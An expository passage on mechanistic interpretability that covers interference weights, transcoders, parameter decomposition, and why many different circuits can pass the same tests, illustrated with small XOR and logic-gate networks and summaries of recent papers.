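| Signal | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |

The second layer also has four neurons and copies the first, so W2 has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. We read each signal as the average of its two neurons. The weight from A to itself is ½·1 + ½·1 = 1, as it should be. But A and C share neuron 1, so the weight from A to C is ½, even though the network is only meant to pass each signal on.

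Of the 36 weights between signals, 6 are the intended connections, 24 are unwanted connections of ½, and 6 are zero. When A alone is active, C reads ½. Subtracting ½ from each reading and applying ReLU removes this error, which is why superposition works well if signals are rarely active together. But if A and B are both active, all four neurons are at 1, so C reads as fully active. C and D together produce exactly the same activations, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

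Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied such unwanted connections, called interference weights, in a small trained network. It compresses 100 signals into 20 numbers and tries to recover them:

```
x' = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)
```

The product WᵀW contains the 10,000 weights between signals. Ideally, each signal would affect only itself. One proposed definition of interference is the difference between the actual weights and the ideal ones. The other depends on whether removing a weight makes the network worse. Both take a lot of computation in a large network.

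An easier way to get a clue about which weights are useful is to train a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. We could try this in a small MLP if we can match the signals of the two networks.

They then built a harder case, with 128 signals in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of intended connections. The useful and useless weights now overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. They describe all of this as preliminary, and they leave open whether we can safely ignore interference weights. These weights are real connections, and they may help explain why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a network.

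Writing out every weight between signals also makes a network much larger. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the source of the earlier example of "IN" and "utions", turned a model with 2.9 million parameters into one with about 331 million. By a rough count, the helpful weights alone outnumbered the original parameters.

### Reading the signs of the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, try to recover shared signals directly from the weights, mainly by looking at whether each weight is positive, negative or zero. An advantage of using signs is that rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change them.

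One proposal is that a network computes a combination such as "x3 and x6" on several neurons at once. In one construction, x3 and x6 both have positive weights into neurons 4 and 10, and each of these neurons computes ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1). The set of neurons, here 4 and 10, is the code for the combination. To find a code, we look for inputs whose columns in the weight matrix have positive entries in the same rows.

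Using more than one neuron for each combination reduces interference. Suppose that "x2 and x4" uses neurons 4 and 7. If x2 and x3 are on, neuron 4 reaches its threshold and outputs 1, although neither combination is present. But neurons 7 and 10 stay at 0, so a later neuron that needs both neurons of a code to be on will not respond.

Adler and colleagues trained small networks on Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false inputs with AND, OR and NOT, and found these sign patterns much more often than expected by chance. For formulas that join several ANDs with OR and contain no NOT, they could extract the codes and the computation from the weights alone. Accuracy falls as formulas get longer, possibly because a layer can hold only a limited number of codes with little overlap.

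Most of this evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer and tasks whose logic the researchers already knew. For deeper networks, they propose splitting each weight matrix into one part that decodes the previous layer's signals and another that re-encodes them for the next layer, but they describe their tests of this as limited. In the example network, the signs of the weights alone also don't show what each neuron does. The weights from the first four sensors have the same signs for a1 and a2, although the two aggregators are different gates. The weight from s5 to a1 is positive, although s5 is silent on binary inputs.

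### Replacing the neurons with a transcoder

Instead of decoding the neurons, we can train a wider network to do the same job with units that are easier to label. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict its output:

```
z  =  ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
output  =  W_dec z + b_dec
```

The units in z, called features, usually far outnumber the original neurons. Training penalizes output errors and the total activation of the features, so only a few are active on each input. Each feature has a reading direction, its row of W_enc, and a writing direction, its column of W_dec.

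Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use this to separate a connection into two factors:

```
contribution of i to j  =  (activation of i) · (writing direction of i · reading direction of j)
```

The activation depends on the input, while the product of the two directions is fixed after training. Multiplying the activation by this product is the same arithmetic as multiplying a sensor's activity by its weight into a1. A transcoder lets researchers read connections between signals in a language model this way, without averaging over inputs or recalculating a gradient for each one. For example, the fixed part of one feature in GPT-2 Small gave the highest scores to word fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the feature responds mainly to Polish surnames.

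They also judged 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, so using transcoders did not seem to make features harder to interpret.

The drawback is that the connections belong to the transcoder, which only approximates the network. If we trained one on the example network's sixteen binary inputs, it could match every output without any counterpart to s5, and it would then fail on (2, 2, 2, 2). Adler and colleagues similarly object that replacing a component is not the same as observing how the original works.

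Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compared neurons with transcoder features in GPT-2 Small on the greater-than task, where earlier researchers had already studied the neurons. Given the year a war began, those neurons suppress earlier end years and promote later ones. Goodfire trained transcoders that predict the outputs of several layers at once, with 589,824 features in total, and they reached a token accuracy of 59%. Some of the features looked relevant, but one of the most influential promoted large numbers almost regardless of the start year, so it could favour 62 even when the war began in 90.

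The comparison is not entirely fair to the transcoders, because Goodfire chose the features from a single sentence with the start year 1711 and then measured them separately. The features might still compare the years correctly when combined, but the task is not divided among them as it is among the neurons. Individual neurons can also form compact circuits, as the subject-verb results showed, so they are worth trying before training a replacement.

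### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It aims to find simple components, only a few of which matter on any one input. A component can include weights from several layers, so it can describe a whole piece of computation rather than a signal at one point.

For the example network, one component could contain all the weights into and out of s1 and s2, another those of s3 and s4, and a third those of s5. These components sum exactly to the original network, except for the aggregators' biases and the weights to the outputs, which we leave in place. On (1, 0, 0, 0), we can delete the components for the second pair and for s5 without changing either output. On every binary input, the number of components we need equals the number of pairs that differ. The spread signal D1 is now inside a single component.

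However, exact addition does not determine the components, because we could also give each sensor its own. Since s1 and s2 are never active together, we would still need exactly as many components as there are differing pairs. Each component would be simpler, but there would be five instead of three, and D1 would again be split in two. The network's behaviour does not determine which version is better, so the choice depends on how we weigh the number of components against their simplicity.

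In their note on interference weights, Olah and colleagues also question whether the weights of separate components should add up to the network's weights. They mention attribution-based parameter decomposition, by Braun and colleagues, as a method that assumes this. Suppose a network has to double two signals that are never active together but has only one number to store them in. It can store one as a positive value and the other as a negative value, then multiply by 2. Each signal needs a weight of 2, and adding these gives 4, but the network uses a single weight of 2 for both. We could call this weight one component. When the signals are not exact opposites, they share only part of their weights, and it is harder to divide the weights into components.

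## How many different circuits pass the same tests

The circuit of s1 to s4 and a1 reproduces y_and on every binary input, and so do 15 larger circuits. Each larger circuit adds s5, its connection to a1, and at least one of s5's four input connections, which can be chosen in 15 ways. These additions don't change the output because s5 is silent on every binary input, whichever of its input connections we keep. All 16 perfect circuits contain the same 13 connections, and removing any of these 13 causes an error.

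Two reasonable ways of choosing among the 16 give opposite results. If we prefer the smallest circuit, we drop s5. If we also test the input (2, 2, 2, 2), where the network gives 19, only the largest circuit passes. With three of its four input connections, s5 is 2 and y_and is 9. With fewer, both are 0.

In a trained network, the number of perfect circuits can be much larger, and they may have less in common.

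### Counting every explanation of a small XOR network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They trained MLPs small enough that they could list every candidate explanation instead of searching for a good one. Their main example computes the XOR of two inputs and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes this study as the closest earlier work to its own.

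They tried two strategies. One was to find a circuit and then work out what it computes. The other was to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry it out.

For the circuit-first strategy, they ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and measured its circuit error (the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the full network). A network of this shape has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections, so there are at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets of connections. They found 85 circuits with a circuit error of zero.

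Each circuit then needs a reading in terms of logic gates. Neurons output numbers, while gates output true or false, so a reading has to specify which of a neuron's values count as true. A reading is consistent if every neuron then acts as a logic gate on the neurons that feed it. In the example network, the aggregator a2 can be 0, 1 or 2. If 1 and 2 both count as true, a2 means "at least one pair differs", and y_or follows from it. If only 2 counts as true, a2 and a1 are both false whether one pair differs or none does. This second reading is inconsistent because y_or has different values in those two cases.

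Méloux and colleagues found an average of 535.8 consistent readings for each of the 85 circuits, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Such a total can include explanations that hardly differ. In the y_and circuit, for example, all five neurons output only 0 or 1 on binary inputs. We can call either value "true" for each neuron, as long as we rename the gates to match, which gives 2⁵ = 32 consistent readings of what most people would call the same algorithm.

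For the algorithm-first strategy, they tested two candidate algorithms. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "either input but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". A mapping assigns a group of neurons to each intermediate step of an algorithm. It is perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1, meaning that the network gives the output the algorithm predicts after every swap of values between two inputs. It is minimal if it includes no unnecessary neurons. They found a total of 159 perfect minimal mappings for the two algorithms.

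These mappings are harder to dismiss than the 85 circuits, because those can include useless neurons, as our larger circuits for y_and do. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarizes the result as non-uniqueness at three levels: a network can have several perfect circuits, each circuit can have several interpretations, and several algorithms can causally match the same network.

### What makes the number grow

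Méloux and colleagues then varied the width of the hidden layers. The median number of explanations rose steeply under both strategies.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Some growth in the number of passing circuits is expected as the network gets wider. An XOR network with two hidden layers has 10 connections at width 2 and 40 at width 5, so the number of possible subsets of connections grows about a billionfold.

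Training one network on up to four logic gates at once lowered the number of explanations. This may be because more of the neurons are then in use, so fewer can be added to a circuit or dropped from it without effect. The problem also occurred in a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the last layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, examined these conditions more systematically in small MLPs trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits, as did simpler tasks. The study reports that networks trained on simpler tasks had one causal pathway and increasingly redundant circuits. The many circuits in such a network are different boundaries drawn around the same mechanism,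 like our 16 circuits for y_and.

The workshop study also tested two ways to make networks sparser, L1 regularization (a penalty on the absolute size of the weights) and orthogonalization. Both correlated only weakly with uniqueness. This is a reason to doubt that sparsity alone will leave just one circuit to find, even if it makes a network easier to read.

In language models, the alternatives can have much less in common. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if its performance on a task is within a small tolerance of the full model's, and compares two circuits by the overlap of their connections:

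```
IoU(C1, C2)  =  connections in both / connections in either
```

By this measure, our 16 circuits for y_and are similar. The two that differ most have 13 and 18 connections, so their overlap is 13/18, or 0.72. In language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found circuits that perform well on many standard tasks but share very little structure. In one case three connections were enough, and the circuit could do without any one of them. The paper argues that superposition naturally produces such alternatives. However, it defines faithfulness only by performance on the task, so a circuit can count as faithful without working like the model in any other way.

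*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examines sets of neurons like those Arora and colleagues traced for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It looks at how much of such a set is necessary, and whether separate parts of it can each do what the whole set does. Alternative sets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This may be because when two answers have similar scores, many different sets of neurons can determine which one scores higher.

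Whether one network has a unique circuit is also a separate question from whether different networks have similar circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries a task variable in each of 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. All 30 had learned to track perfectly whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. The paper tested every set of hidden units by patching in their values from another input and measuring how often this had the predicted effect. When patching had to work at least 90% of the time, the smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

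The same study compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting point. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name, and all six models were at least 98.9% accurate. The researchers checked all 10,296 pairs of the 144 attention heads. No pair was enough in GPT-2 small, which needed three heads, but exactly one pair was enough in each of the other five. So a network can have a unique smallest circuit even when another network with the same behaviour has a smallest circuit of a different size.

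### Two circuits under every test

Harder tests may distinguish circuits that are all perfect on the ordinary inputs. The post series "Which Circuit is it?" tries this on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two tanh neurons each. It identifies each circuit by the neurons it keeps and initially gives it as many connections as possible. Two leading candidates, #34 and #44, both gave the right answer on all four binary inputs.

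| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to the inputs | #34 agrees with the network's answer more often than #44 |
| Stretched inputs, such as (0, 10) for (0, 1) | No clear winner |
| Normal values for neurons inside the circuit | #34 follows the network slightly more closely |
| Extreme values for neurons inside the circuit | Most circuits pass |
| Normal values for neurons outside the circuit | #34 and #44 both pass |
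| Extreme values for neurons outside the circuit | Every circuit fails |

With noise, #34 gave the same true-or-false answer as the network more often overall than #44 did, but on inputs near (0, 0), the output of #34 seemed to follow the network's output less closely.

The rankings also depended on training. The original network's training included noisy inputs. In a version trained with almost no noise, #44 did better than a third circuit, #47, on noisy inputs but worse on stretched ones. Some circuits outperformed the full network on certain noisy inputs. Training without noise constrains the network only at the four binary inputs, so its behaviour on other inputs is partly accidental, and a circuit's agreement with the network on those inputs is weak evidence for the circuit.

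To intervene inside a circuit, the experimenters changed the same neuron in the circuit and in the full network, then compared the effects on the output. Extreme values were uninformative, probably because they push all the circuits into the same flat region of tanh. To intervene outside a circuit, they changed a neuron that only the full network has, which should not affect the output if the circuit is a complete explanation. Extreme values of these outside neurons changed the output for every circuit. Fixing s5 at 1 also changes the output for our y_and circuit, although s5 never takes that value on binary inputs. Averaged over the four kinds of intervention, #34 did better than #44, but the difference was too small to decide between them.

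The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, splits the network into the circuit and everything else, then patches each part between a clean and a corrupted input in both directions, which gives four scores. The last column of the next table gives these scores for our y_and circuit, with (0, 0, 0, 0) as the clean input and (2, 2, 2, 2) as the corrupted one. The network normally outputs 0 on the clean input and 19 on the corrupted one.

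| Score | Patch | Passes if | y_and after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean circuit into the corrupted run | The clean output returns | 0, pass |
| Necessity | Corrupted circuit into the clean run | The clean output disappears | 19, pass |
| Completeness | Everything else, clean, into the corrupted run | The clean output does not return | 0, fail |
| Independence | Everything else, corrupted, into the clean run | The clean output remains | 19, fail |

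The first two tests cannot detect s5 because they overwrite a1, which blocks any signal from s5. The last two tests change s5 and let a1 respond. The circuit would pass all four tests if they used only binary inputs.

In the post, too, several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only #34 had the highest scores for both completeness and independence, because of how the neurons outside it behaved.

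This determined which neurons to keep but not which connections. Several versions of #34 with different connections got identical scores. For some pairs, neither version contained the other, so we could not choose between them just by deleting surplus connections. The post suggests that activation-based tests may have reached their limit and that the next step is to study the weights. Edge patching might distinguish some versions, but not our 15 larger circuits for y_and, because their extra connections never affect the output on binary inputs.

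### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we need a unique explanation to understand a network, but may not need one just to predict or control it. This works for y_and on binary inputs, where all 16 circuits predict the output correctly and show that silencing a1 turns it off. But their predictions differ on (2, 2, 2, 2), and Chen and colleagues' experiment with harmful responses suggests that a circuit that predicts well may be a poor guide to control. We can therefore rely on agreement between circuits only for the inputs and interventions on which it has been checked.

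Another answer is to demand stricter tests. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that one intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. They recommend stating what operation the component is supposed to perform, then designing an intervention for which the rival accounts predict different results. One of their examples is a study of movement planning in mice, in which activity that predicted a movement appeared in both halves of the brain. The two halves might have maintained this activity independently, redundantly, or by depending on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either side could therefore restore the other, which silencing only one side would not have established.

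*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, makes the tests stricter in a different way, by replacing samples with proofs. One of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*'s guarantees covers every input within a set distance of the test inputs:

```
|C(z) - M(z)| ≤ δ    for every z within ε of a test input
```

A second guarantee covers every value that the excluded parts could have across a range of inputs. To check the first guarantee, the method combines the circuit and the full network into one network with shared inputs, then runs a verifier, a program that either proves a property or finds an exception. In experiments on image networks, circuits chosen by sampling could stop agreeing with the full network after even infinitesimal changes.

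Our circuit for y_and meets the first guarantee exactly (δ = 0) if each input can vary by up to 0.05 around 0 or 1. It fails if inputs can vary by up to 0.1, because on (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1), s5 is 0.4, so the network outputs 1 and the circuit outputs 0.

Another possibility is that many of the circuits pass only because the tests are lenient. The output y_or supports this. If we leave s5 aside and count y_or as on when it is above 0.5, 16 circuits are perfect, because a1 can keep any combination of its connections from the four sensors or be absent. If we require the exact value, only one of the 16 remains.

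Requiring small circuits also reduces the number, but how much depends on what we mean by "small". *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates this with a network of six components whose outputs are joined by XOR:

```
v1 = x2
v2 = v3 = x1
v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
v6 = x2 XOR x2 = 0
```

Equal components cancel, so the network outputs x2. Checking all 63 non-empty sets of components gives the following counts.

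| Requirement | Circuits that meet it |
|---|---|
| Gives x2 on every input | 16 |
| Also breaks if we remove one particular component (quasi-minimal) | 16 |
| Also breaks if we remove any single component (locally minimal) | 8 |
| Also contains no smaller working circuit (subset-minimal) | 5 |
| Has the fewest components of any working circuit (cardinally minimal) | 1 |

The five subset-minimal circuits are v1 alone and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. Their computations differ, since v1 reads x2 directly while the pairs calculate x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2). If we choose the smallest circuit, we get v1, but removing any one of v1 to v5 from the full network changes its output.

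Showing that the excluded parts do not matter would not decide between the 16 working circuits either. In each one, the excluded components cancel, even when we give them all their values from another input, so every circuit passes the tests for completeness and independence. Changing v2 alone does flip the output, which is an argument for including it, but the same argument applies to all of v1 to v5 and leads to a circuit with five components instead of one. As with s5, minimality favours the smaller circuit, while sensitivity to excluded parts favours the larger.

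Some circuits therefore pass only because the tests are lenient, and comparing exact outputs or testing excluded neurons can rule them out. The XOR components show that more than one circuit can still pass stricter tests, because the network contains several ways to get the answer.

We can then look for what the successful circuits have in common. This is very informative for y_and, where all 16 circuits share 13 connections, but not for the six XOR components, where v1 alone and the pair v2 and v4 share nothing. Hu and colleagues suggest also looking at a higher level, and cite evidence that the algorithm in a language model can stay relatively consistent while the components that carry it out change. There is also evidence that some components have a stable role. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a comparison in GPT-2 Medium, where completing a sentence with a name and answering questions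 about coloured objects share about 78% of their most important attention heads.

### How hard it is to search for the best circuit

We can count the perfect circuits only in very small networks. The example network has seven hidden neurons, so there are 128 possible sets of them. The digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues studied has 30, which gives more than a billion sets before we consider connections.

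In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that it is NP-hard to find a circuit within a given size that gives the same output as an MLP on a single input, or to report that none exists. This means no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Some related problems are even harder.

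Many of these problems remain hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of algorithm that are allowed to fail occasionally. Their proofs concern the worst case, so particular trained networks could be easier, but the researchers argue that experimental results with existing search methods give little reason to expect this.

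A more modest, achievable goal is a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and has at least one neuron that we know it needs, though it may also contain useless ones. To find one, we put the neurons in any order and imagine removing them one by one. The full network works and the empty one does not, so some removal must break the behaviour, and the circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal. We can find such a removal by repeatedly halving the range, which takes a number of tests proportional to the logarithm of the network's size.

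Suppose we test y_and on the input (1, 0, 1, 0), removing neurons in the order s5, a2, s2, s4, s3, s1, a1. The circuit still gives 1 after four removals, but it gives 0 after six and after five. These three tests show that s1, s3 and a1 are enough and that this circuit needs s3. But if s3 comes first in the order, three tests return the entire network as the circuit, with s3 as the neuron it needs.

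To find a locally minimal circuit, we keep trying to remove each remaining part until every single removal breaks the behaviour. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, the number of tests then grows with the square of the number of parts. The result can still depend on the order in which we try the removals, and it may not be the smallest circuit that works. If we start with all six XOR components and try removing one at a time, we can remove only v6. Removing any one of the other five then breaks the behaviour, even though v1 alone would be enough.
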